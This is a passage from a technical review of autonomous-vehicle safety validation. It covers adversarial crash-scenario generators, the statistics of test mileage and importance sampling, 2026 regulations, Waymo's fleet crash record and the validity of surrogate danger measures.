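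A full gradient would also include how the planner's reaction changes when the other cars move. KING leaves this out, which saves time and lets it attack systems whose software provides no gradients. With three minutes of computing per scene, KING found collisions in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 75.8% for the full gradient and 68.3% for the best method without gradients. However, KING's objective doesn't account for how likely a driver is to move in the chosen way.

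STRIVE, the method of Rempe and colleagues, uses a model learned from real traffic to favor plausible scenarios. They trained a network on nuScenes to compress each vehicle's future path into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the path from that list. The network also estimates how probable each list is in a given scene. STRIVE searches over these lists instead of steering commands and penalizes improbable ones. It can alter every vehicle at once and doesn't choose an attacker in advance. The search objective gives the most weight to whichever car is closest to hitting the ego vehicle.

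Compared with direct control of one car's movements, the learned model cut the attacker's average acceleration from 2.00 to 0.98 m/s² and the share of attackers that left the drivable area from 16.5% to 10.8%. But Rempe and colleagues had to make the realism penalty weaker for the likely attacker than for other cars, because the training data contained no collisions and a strong penalty made it difficult to cause one.

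After finding a crash, STRIVE keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path that would have let the ego vehicle avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scene. Against a rule-based planner, the attacks raised the collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4% of scenes, and STRIVE found such a path for 86.8% of the crashes.

A search for maximum danger may keep finding the same kind of crash. To avoid this, *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible results into 4,000 cells according to how much the attacker's steering changed, when the impact came and from which direction. The program keeps the most dangerous scenario in each cell and restarts its search more often near empty cells. A tester can request, for example, a late impact from the left. In three nuPlan scenes, CaDRE filled 54 to 57% of the cells, while no other method filled more than 29%.

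CaDRE starts from real trajectories and limits the changes to 2 m/s² of acceleration and 22.5 degrees of steering. These limits don't guarantee realism. With its wheels at 22.5 degrees, an ordinary car turns with a radius of about 7 metres, which it couldn't do at 10 m/s without skidding. CaDRE also ignores lanes and barriers, and it gives the maximum danger score to any collision with the ego vehicle, even one the ego vehicle couldn't have avoided.

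### SEAL and RCG

In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier attackers were too aggressive and didn't react to the ego vehicle. In CAT, one of the earlier methods, a trajectory predictor proposes 32 paths for the attacker. CAT chooses the path that would have hit the ego vehicle most often in the ego vehicle's recent drives, and the attacker follows it whatever the ego vehicle does.

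SEAL uses the same 32 candidates but scores each one by the sum of two quantities:

closeness = exp(−*d* / 8) and disruption = 1 − exp(−*s* / 8).

Here *d* is the smallest distance between the two vehicles in metres, and *s* is the sum of the ego vehicle's distances from its previous path at each time step. A near miss at 2 metres has a closeness of 0.78. A path that forces the ego vehicle to swerve can therefore score highly without a collision. A network estimates both quantities in advance, which avoids simulating every candidate.

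The attacker follows the chosen path until shortly before the moment of greatest risk, then switches to a policy that reacts to the ego vehicle by choosing one-second manoeuvres, which Stoler and colleagues call skills. The policy learned its choices from examples of driving that ended in a collision or near miss. These examples came from simulated cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, although Stoler and colleagues describe the skills as human-like.

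In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 144 real crash scenes from about 1,000 surveillance videos and reconstructed the approximate paths of 385 road users. They left out unavoidable collisions and labelled each manoeuvre as safe, neutral or unsafe.

They then trained a network to place similar behaviour close together. They trained it first on Waymo recordings, labelled by whether a road user's real movement was safer than a counterfactual probe, and then on the crashes. To choose an attack, RCG takes the six candidate paths that come closest to the ego vehicle and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. This rule can replace the scoring in either CAT or SEAL, but it can't add a manoeuvre that the predictor didn't propose.

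To test these methods, Stoler and colleagues trained driving agents by trial and error on 400 Waymo scenes, with or without attacks. They then ran seven tests. Two used unmodified recordings, one with ordinary scenes and one with scenes that had high SafeShift scores. The other five used attacks on the ordinary scenes. The table gives averages over four training runs. GOOSE is an earlier method that learns to reshape the attacker's path.

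| Attacks used in training | Success, ordinary scenes | Success, risky recordings | Success, all seven tests | Crashed, all seven | Left the road, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 29.0% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| GOOSE | 43.5% | 23.0% | 31.2% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| CAT | 50.5% | 29.5% | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 52.2% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 54.5% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
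| SEAL with RCG | 55.5% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

RCG raised overall success by about 3 points with SEAL and nearly 4 with CAT, mostly because the agents left the road less often, while crash rates hardly changed. On the risky recordings, adding RCG to SEAL made no difference. SEAL's original results look stronger, at 59% success on ordinary scenes compared with 48% without attacks, but those figures are medians, which can stay high even if one training run goes badly.

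RCG made the attacks more realistic by one measure. Stoler and colleagues compared the attackers' accelerations with those of the original drivers using the Wasserstein distance, for which lower is better. The distance was 0.617 for GOOSE, 0.291 for CAT, 0.160 for SEAL and 0.117 for SEAL with RCG. The same measure for turning barely differed between methods. The tested agents also succeeded more often against the more realistic attacks, in 39% of scenes from SEAL with RCG compared with 33% from SEAL alone.

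Even the best agent in these experiments failed in almost half of the ordinary scenes, so a failure under attack doesn't show that the attack caused it. The training benefits may also differ for a planner that already drives well.

### Generators from 2026

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds its traffic model like a language model. The model selects each vehicle's next movement from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate, using probabilities learned from Waymo recordings. Such a model can be seen as a simple world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop.

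SaFeR limits the attacker to its 20 most probable movements at each decision and picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the ego vehicle. A second network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, estimates whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision. SaFeR rejects movements that fail this check unless every option fails.

Cui and colleagues compared SaFeR with four earlier generators on 1,000 Waymo scenes. They first replayed the human driver's path and counted collisions. They then let Diffusion Planner, one of the imitation planners that Canevaro and colleagues tested, drive the ego vehicle, and counted a scene as solvable if the planner handled it. The last two columns measure how far the attackers' speeds and accelerations differ from real ones, and lower is better.

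| Generator | Hit the replayed ego vehicle | Solved by Diffusion Planner | Speed difference | Acceleration difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 0.566 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |

SaFeR had the highest solution rate and the most realistic movements. When Cui and colleagues removed the avoidability check, the solution rate fell to 52.7% while the collision rate rose only to 82.7%. This is good evidence that the check removes many scenes that Diffusion Planner can't solve.

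It is weaker evidence that those scenes were unavoidable. Diffusion Planner caused collisions in 21% of Canevaro and colleagues' new-city scenarios, so it is far from an ideal driver. It also drove the ego vehicle in a third of the interactions used to train the avoidability check, which may favour SaFeR. A solution rate of 86.5% means that a current planner handled most of the attacks, so the tests could be either fair or too easy.

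*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written description, such as "the car ahead brakes hard", which a language model translates into precise conditions. In this example, the leading car must brake at more than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene. A checking program returns any errors to the language model for correction.

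The method then solves for the attack and the response separately. If a program optimises both at once, the term that protects the ego vehicle can push the attacker away and cancel the attack. Zeng and colleagues therefore plan the attack against an ego vehicle that hasn't reacted, fix the attacker's path, then look for a safe response, and accept the scene only if they find a safe response. Their method produced valid scenes at a rate 0.14 higher than a conventional weighted cost tuned for each type of scenario. From descriptions, it produced at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent.

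*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) creates danger through the starting arrangement of the traffic instead of through hostile behaviour, and *CriticalScenes* (2026) generates photorealistic scenes. The published results don't show which 2026 generator is strongest, because they use different datasets and different rules for what counts as a valid scene. SaFeR's results come from Waymo and nuPlan, and those of Zeng and colleagues come from nuScenes and CommonRoad.

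### Does a generated crash show a fault in the planner?

If a car swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away, the crash is no evidence of how good the planner is. Avoiding a swerve that no driver would make may not be worth much either. A 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describes the central challenge for all such methods as balancing exposing failures with keeping scenes plausible.

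The usual way to check that a generated crash was avoidable is to show that another driver could have escaped it. Hanselmann and colleagues used a rule-based expert with exact information about the traffic, and it failed in about 20% of KING's scenes, though a better expert might have escaped some of those crashes. A successful escape can also be misleading. STRIVE looks for one when it already knows what every other car will do, so the ego vehicle may start to move away before a real driver could have seen any danger.

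Zeng and colleagues deal with this more carefully. They keep the ego vehicle on its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible. Their search for a response still uses the attacker's later movements, so they also check whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use them, would avoid the crash. This is the most convincing of the solvability checks described here, although it still depends on the chosen reaction time, as the cut-in example showed.

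Realism is harder to establish. The measures for SEAL, RCG and SaFeR compare overall distributions of speed, acceleration or turning, so they don't distinguish braking at 3 m/s² for a red light from braking just as hard to make the car behind crash. SaFeR's limit to probable movements has a similar weakness, because a driver who repeatedly picks the most threatening of 20 plausible movements may still be implausible.

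Tightening the limit from 20 permitted movements to 10 cut the share of scenes in which SaFeR hit the replayed ego vehicle from 76.1% to 20.3%. Loosening it to 50 raised the share only slightly, to 79.4%, but tripled the speed difference. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this tension as recurring. Real crashes also involve unusual driving, so penalizing anything unusual can remove the events that testers most want. For this reason, Stoler and colleagues didn't count leaving the road as unrealistic when they evaluated RCG.

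Crash data give the most direct answer because they show what people did before real collisions. RCG's attacks caused more near misses and glancing impacts than SEAL's, and fewer side-on impacts. Stoler and colleagues consider this pattern closer to real crashes. Training without the crash data also lowered the agents' average success from 42.8% to 38.4%. But the sample is small, with 144 hand-picked scenes, and the selection favoured clear footage and subtle reactions. It supports the claim that some attacks resemble real crashes, but can't show how common such crashes are.

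### Testing and training

For testing, one plausible and avoidable crash is enough to reveal a fault. Most of STRIVE's head-on crashes, and most of those from behind, happened under every setting of the rule-based planner because it couldn't change lanes. The developers could learn this without knowing how often such scenarios occur on the road. But a failure rate on generated scenes can't be used as a crash rate for the road, because estimating a crash rate requires a method that keeps track of real probabilities.

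Generated tests are also poorly suited to comparing planners. If the search adapts to each planner, the planners are tested on different scenes, but reusing the same scenes puts the planner that the search originally attacked at a disadvantage. When Hanselmann and colleagues fine-tuned a planner only on ordinary traffic, its collision rate on held-out KING scenes fell from 100% to 57%. The attackers' paths were fixed by then, so even a slightly different driving style could avoid some crashes, and testing the new version fairly requires a new search.

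Even an unrealistic scene can be useful in training if it makes the planner drive better elsewhere. Hanselmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same planner on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenes, and its collision rate on the handcrafted intersections fell from 17.5% to 8.1%. After fine-tuning on ordinary scenes alone, the rate was 19.5%. This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond the generator's own scenes, at least within CARLA.

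However, training on more dangerous scenarios doesn't always improve driving. Agents trained against GOOSE did worse on both sets of unmodified recordings than agents trained without attacks. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their rule-based planner on hard and ordinary scenes together, collisions fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in the hard scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in the ordinary ones. They then added a separate set of parameters for dangerous situations and a network that determines when to use it. With these additions, the planner collided in 54.3% of the hard scenes, and the ordinary rate returned to 4.6%.

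Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a planner on their generated scenes reduced its failures in critical situations more than fine-tuning it on the original scenes did. The size of the improvement depended on how much headway the ego vehicle kept in the example responses used for fine-tuning, not on which generator produced the attacks.

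## Testing in proportion to real-world frequency

Statisticians argue that a test supports a claim about safety only if the tester knows how often its scenarios occur on the road. Operators apply the same principle when they compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers, and regulators apply it when they set a maximum rate of harm.

The simplest way to test situations as often as they really occur is to drive on real roads, but this requires driving very long distances.

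### The mileage problem

Suppose a vehicle has a probability *r* of being in a fatal crash in any given mile. If the miles are independent, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a developer must drive so far that a vehicle with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives

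*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that autonomous cars match human drivers requires 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

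This only puts an upper limit on the rate. Measuring the rate takes much longer, because the margin of error on a count of *x* events is about 1.96 / √*x* of the count. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. The table applies both calculations to the three human rates that Kalra and Paddock use.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed to measure the rate within 20% |
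|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving can't establish a fatality rate before a vehicle goes on sale, although it can provide some evidence about injuries and crashes. Their figures assume that the vehicle stays the same. A software update may change *r*, so strictly speaking the count of test miles should start again after each major update.

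### Weighting failures by frequency

A tester can avoid most of this driving by splitting the risk into two parts. For each type of scenario *i*, let *λ*ᵢ be the number of times a vehicle meets it per mile, and *F*ᵢ the probability that the planner crashes when it does. The expected number of crashes per mile is then

*λ*₁*F*₁ + *λ*₂*F*₂ + *λ*₃*F*₃ + …

Ordinary traffic data can supply the frequency of each scenario, and simulation can supply the probability that a planner fails in it. Scoring planners without these frequencies can rank them in the wrong order. In the next example, the only hazards are a car cutting in and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

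| | Encounters per million miles | Planner A crashes in | Planner B crashes in | A's crashes per million miles | B's crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 20 | 20% | 10% | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 4.1 | 12 |

A stress test with 1,000 scenarios of each type would produce about 200 crashes for planner A and 101 for planner B. Planner B would look about twice as safe, but it would crash about three times as often on the road.

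The answer also depends on the weights being right. If pedestrians stepped out ten times as often, the totals would be 40.1 for planner A and 30 for planner B, and B would be safer. The tester would get the same totals by counting hitting a pedestrian as ten times as bad as hitting a car, which would be reasonable. A full calculation therefore also multiplies each term by the severity of the crash.

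Most of the harder tests have no real-world frequency weights. For example, Fail2Drive includes roadworks with a warning sign but no cones, and nobody knows how often drivers meet them. The share of a dataset made up of held-out high-risk recordings is known, but in datasets selected for interaction, that share isn't a frequency per mile.

### Importance sampling

When the frequencies are known, the tester can still run the rare scenarios far more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* on the road, *t*(*x*) its probability in the test and *F*(*x*) the probability of a crash. Multiplying and dividing by *t*(*x*) changes nothing:

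Σ *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*) = Σ *t*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *t*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*).

The left side is the average crash rate in real traffic. The right side is an average over the test, in which each crash counts as *p*(*x*) / *t*(*x*) instead of 1. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, as long as the test can produce every scenario in which the planner might crash.

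In the example, pedestrians stepping out make up 0.2% of encounters on the road but 50% of the test, so each pedestrian crash counts as 0.004. Each cut-in crash counts as 2. Planner A's 200 pedestrian crashes add up to 0.8, which over 2,000 tests is 0.0004 per encounter, or 4 per million miles. Planner B's 100 pedestrian crashes add up to 0.4 and its one cut-in crash adds 2, which gives 12 per million miles, so the weighted results correctly rank Planner A as safer.

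But planner B's figure depends almost entirely on one crash, so the estimate can be badly wrong in a single test even though it is unbiased. If the planner crashes in 0.1% of cut-ins, a test of 1,000 cut-ins will produce no crash 37% of the time, and the estimate will then be 2 per million miles instead of 12.

The remedy is a better testing distribution *t*. If each scenario always ends the same way, the ideal *t* picks scenarios in proportion to *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*), their contribution to real crashes. Every test would then end in a crash with a weight equal to the true crash rate, so one run would be enough. Nobody can do this without already knowing where the planner fails, so testers estimate *F* using a simpler driving model. A good estimate still greatly reduces the driving needed.

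### Dense reinforcement learning

Long drives make the weights harder to control. A few minutes of traffic contain thousands of small decisions by other drivers, and a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the tester alters many decisions, a handful of drives can get very large weights and dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) avoids this problem by altering very few of the simulated cars' decisions. Most of the time, the cars around the test vehicle pick their actions at random, with probabilities taken from a model of recorded human driving. At critical moments, a neural network raises the probability that one nearby car does something dangerous.

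Suppose the traffic model gives a car a 0.001 probability of cutting in at some moment, and the network raises this to 0.5. If the car cuts in and the test vehicle hits it, the crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the car stays in its lane and a crash happens later for another reason, that crash gets a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. Decisions whose probabilities the network doesn't change multiply the weight by 1.

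The network learns when to intervene by trial and error, and is rewarded for making the final estimate less variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly here because nearly all the time steps in a drive are uneventful, so the network learns nothing about crashes from them. Feng and colleagues deleted those steps from the training data and joined the critical ones, which made the useful information "dense". They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

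This method estimates a crash rate, which an adversarial search does not. If the network intervenes at the wrong moments, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased, because the weights correct for its interventions.

However, the estimate is unbiased only for the traffic model. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be roughly ten times too low. If the model has no closed lanes or police officers directing traffic, reweighting can't account for them. The model also requires many miles of recordings, since measuring within 20% how often drivers do something that happens once in 10 million miles takes 96 such events, or almost a billion miles. The method still has a large practical advantage, because any car with sensors can collect those recordings, and testers can reuse them for every new version of the software.

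### Scenario tests in official rules

Official rules also divide driving into scenarios, but they rely more on documents and expert judgement than on a calculated crash rate. ISO 34502, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, is a voluntary procedure for evaluating automated driving on motorways. It concentrates on reasonably foreseeable crashes that a competent, careful human driver could prevent. The foreseeability requirement ties the tests to frequency, since testers need traffic data to decide which cut-ins are too unusual to include. The requirement also deliberately excludes the rarest events.

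The United Nations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for authorities that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, as in Europe and Japan. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for the parties to a separate agreement, including the United States. Each of these countries decides how much of the regulation to put into national law and can decline in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

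Both versions centre on a safety case, in which the manufacturer sets out the evidence that its system is safe within its operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-road tests among the required evidence for the global version. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This monitoring matters for the statistical argument because reports from vehicles in service can supply frequencies that nobody had before release.

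China has gone further towards binding tests with GB 44721-2026, which it issued on 30 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one within their domain. According to the industry ministry, as reported in NewlyPossible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), inspectors review the manufacturer's safety file and then confirm it with track, road and simulation tests. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. How demanding this is depends on how inspectors apply it. Comparing average death rates would run into the mileage problem. Inspectors could compare responses to a fixed list of scenarios in only a few days, but this would cover nothing outside the list.

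The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA is preparing an advance notice on minimum standards to seek comments before it proposes any rule. NHTSA had planned to publish the notice in October 2026, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, doesn't list it among the agency's actions, so it had probably not appeared by then. NHTSA is also taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may have chapters on work zones and test methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

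Officials' descriptions of these rules don't mention any requirement that tests differ from the system's training data. Regulators ask whether a system is safe throughout its domain, and a company may train it on anything, including the test scenarios if it knows them. A planner that has memorised the usual roadworks could therefore pass a roadworks test. NHTSA wants its future tests to be repeatable, which would make them fair to manufacturers but also easy to train for.

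This may change, as Japan has been collecting views on end-to-end systems under Regulation No. 185, and GlobalAutoRegs lists unknown scenarios and training data among the topics. Governments and companies broadly agreed that the existing regulation already applies to such systems, so any new requirement is likely to be an amendment. Under the UN group's proposed schedule, its final drafts would be ready by January 2029. China is also consulting on guidance for testing end-to-end systems, with comments due on 10 December 2026.

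### What fleet crash rates can show

Waymo has now driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but after release and with passengers on board. Its comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, Streetsblog reports.

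An 82% reduction in injuries over 270 million miles is strong evidence. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would injure about 208 people over that distance, so the reduction is much too large to be luck. A fair comparison still needs human rates from similar roads. At the human rate, there would be only about three deaths over the same distance, so a difference in deaths is hard to establish.

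Crash rates matter more than crash counts when a fleet's mileage changes. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles fell. For example, if crashes tripled while mileage grew fivefold, the crash rate per mile would fall by 40%.

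Even so, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Waymo had begun offering driverless freeway rides a year earlier, when its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said "the edge cases are different" on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo paused these rides in May 2026 because its cars had driven into closed work zones, and it recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June. The rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

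On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV imposed its restriction on 11 November, calling the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard, and Waymo then suspended the service in other states too. The company says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

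The crash record is consistent with the restriction. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash rate, however close it came to the workers. Even if it had hit someone, the average would hardly have changed. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through an active closure. If Waymo's injury rate were ten times the human average in those miles and 82% below it everywhere else, the overall reduction would still round to 82%.

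More driving is a slow way to measure such a risk. On the same assumption, 270 million miles include 27,000 miles of closures. If no crashes occurred in those miles, the 3/*r* rule would establish only that the rate there was below one crash per 9,000 miles, which would not reassure road workers. Much of Waymo's driving is also on city streets, so its record contains even less evidence about freeway closures than its total distance suggests.

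The three cars in the Burlingame closure also illustrate a weakness in the mileage calculation, which treats each mile as an independent trial. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas one human driver's inattention doesn't make the next driver inattentive. Software failures therefore come in clusters, and a fleet can drive a long way without a failure until a new kind of closure appears.

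Construction zones are one of several such cases. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut in San Francisco. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that federal standards should test such exceptions directly, because a robotaxi that is safer than a human driver on average can still cause serious trouble when an ambulance needs it to move.

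This is a good argument against relying on the average alone, but a developer with limited time still needs frequencies to know whether closures or flooded streets put more people at risk. An average over all miles also spreads the danger across everyone on the road, although most of the danger in a work zone falls on the crew. The failure probability within work zones matters most to them, and the DMV's conditions for lifting the restriction address it directly by requiring Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can't show this with uneventful miles elsewhere, however many its cars drive.

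## Do scenario scores pick out dangerous situations?

Stoler and colleagues use the scenes with the highest danger scores as a substitute for rarer and worse events. This only makes sense if the score rises with danger. A score computed from positions and speeds might instead rise with something that often accompanies danger, such as crowding or fast driving. We can't tell which from the Waymo recordings, because they contain almost no crashes to compare the scores with.

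*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* calls a measure valid if it closely approximates the actual probability and severity of an accident. For a measure that sorts situations into dangerous and harmless, sensitivity is the share of dangerous situations it labels dangerous, and specificity is the share of harmless situations it labels harmless.

A score can have high sensitivity and specificity even if most of the situations it flags as dangerous are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 recordings are dangerous, and a score has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 9 of the dangerous recordings and 1,998 of the others. Dangerous recordings are about 4.5 times as common among the flagged recordings as in the full set, but they still make up fewer than 1 in 200 of those flagged. Someone who searches recordings by hand can discard the false alarms. If the false alarms stay in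 a test set, a predictor's average result mostly reflects its performance on harmless recordings.

The review doesn't give these rates for particular measures, because they depend on how an engineer implements each one. Researchers can check a score against crash records, near-crashes labeled by people, or the failures of several driving systems. Crash records are the most direct evidence, but crashes are rare. Near-crashes are more common, but annotators usually reserve the label for events in which someone had to brake or swerve hard. That leaves out situations in which a driver avoided danger by slowing down early, which are the reason SafeShift uses a counterfactual probe. Driving-system failures are easy to collect, but a scene can be difficult for software without being dangerous.

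### Near misses and crashes on the same roads

Traffic engineers usually compare near misses with crashes for a stretch of road, where they can add up events over years. The largest recent study of this kind is *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Virginia Tech. It compared hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Android Auto for navigation. In a typical month, 18 times as many segments had a hard-braking event as had a crash.

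Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after allowing for traffic volume, road type, ramps and number of lanes. The association was statistically significant but much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model relates crashes to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such models, a segment with ten times as much hard braking would have 10^0.23 = 1.7 times the crash rate in Virginia but only 10^0.02 = 1.05 times the rate in California. By comparison, a ramp on a Californian segment is associated with about 3.5 times the crash rate.

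The model may understate the association. Ramps cause both braking and crashes, so adjusting for them removes some of the association. The braking rates also come from a single month, and noise in them pulls the coefficient towards zero. On one Californian freeway segment where two busy freeways meet, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the state's average freeway, and more than 80 crashes happened in ten years. But the study compares places, so it doesn't show that a particular hard-braking event nearly became a crash.

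Extreme value methods go further and turn near misses into an expected number of crashes. An engineer films a junction and records a margin for each conflict, such as the post-encroachment time, where a margin of zero means a crash. Few or none of the filmed conflicts reach zero, so the engineer fits a curve to the closest ones and extends it. In the simplest version,

expected crashes = *N* × e^(−*u*/*σ*),

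where *N* is the number of conflicts with a margin below a threshold *u*, and *σ* is the average amount by which those margins fall short of *u*. Suppose 200 conflicts a year have margins below 1 second, and these margins average 0.80 seconds. Then *σ* is 0.2 and the formula gives 200 × e⁻⁵, or about 1.3 crashes a year. If the average margin is 0.75 seconds, it gives 3.7. A change of a twentieth of a second nearly triples the estimate.

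Results in practice have been mixed. According to *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, Songchitruksa and Tarko had promising results with an early version that used the closest conflict in each block of time. Zheng and colleagues later studied lane changes on freeways and found that using every conflict beyond a threshold worked better. They confirmed that conflicts can be used to estimate crashes, but their prediction error was relatively high.

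These methods also assume that crashes have the same causes as near misses and are just more extreme. If attentive drivers account for most near misses and distracted drivers for most crashes, a curve fitted to near misses will predict crashes poorly. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that surrogate measures rank severity reliably but can't quantify absolute risk. It notes that many conflicts with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. A reliable ranking would be enough for SafeShift, which only has to find the riskiest fifth of a dataset.

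### Recordings of real crashes

Recordings of individual crashes offer a more direct test of such rankings. In the 100-Car study, 100 cars with recording equipment covered about 2 million miles of everyday driving in a year. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 180 sequences from this study that contained a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones to test whether each of several measures crossed an alarm threshold before the sequence ended. The paper repeated the test on crashes from SHRP2, a much larger study with different equipment, places and drivers.

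The table gives the average specificity over all thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences. Random guessing would give 5%. The warning time is the longest average warning that a measure gave while at least 90% of its alarms were correct.

| Measure | Specificity, 100-Car | Specificity, SHRP2 | Warning time, 100-Car | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, in two dimensions | 80.1% | 52.0% | 3.29 s | 1.83 s |
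| Time difference at the conflict point | 84.0% | 44.2% | 2.94 s | 0.75 s |
| Emergency index (evasive braking needed) | 83.9% | 45.0% | 3.45 s | 2.09 s |
| Generalised surrogate safety measure | 82.8% | 76.5% | 3.49 s | 2.63 s |
| Network trained on 100-Car events | 97.1% | 85.9% | 4.32 s | 5.96 s |

Every measure did far better than guessing, so movement contains information about danger. But the first three measures, which closely resemble those in SafeShift, raised false alarms in about half of the safe SHRP2 sequences, compared with a fifth or fewer in the 100-Car data. These three are fixed formulas with no training data to overfit, so the extra false alarms must come from differences between the recordings, such as the kinds of crash and the way researchers reconstructed the movements.

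The test was also easier than SafeShift's task in two ways. First, Li, Zhong and colleagues excluded safe driving with any deceleration above 1.5 m/s², so the measures had to distinguish emergencies from calm driving, but not from ordinary firm braking at a red light. Second, they counted an alarm as correct if it came just before impact, when the time to collision is usually short. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these measures can detect a crash in progress than that they can detect a situation likely to lead to one.

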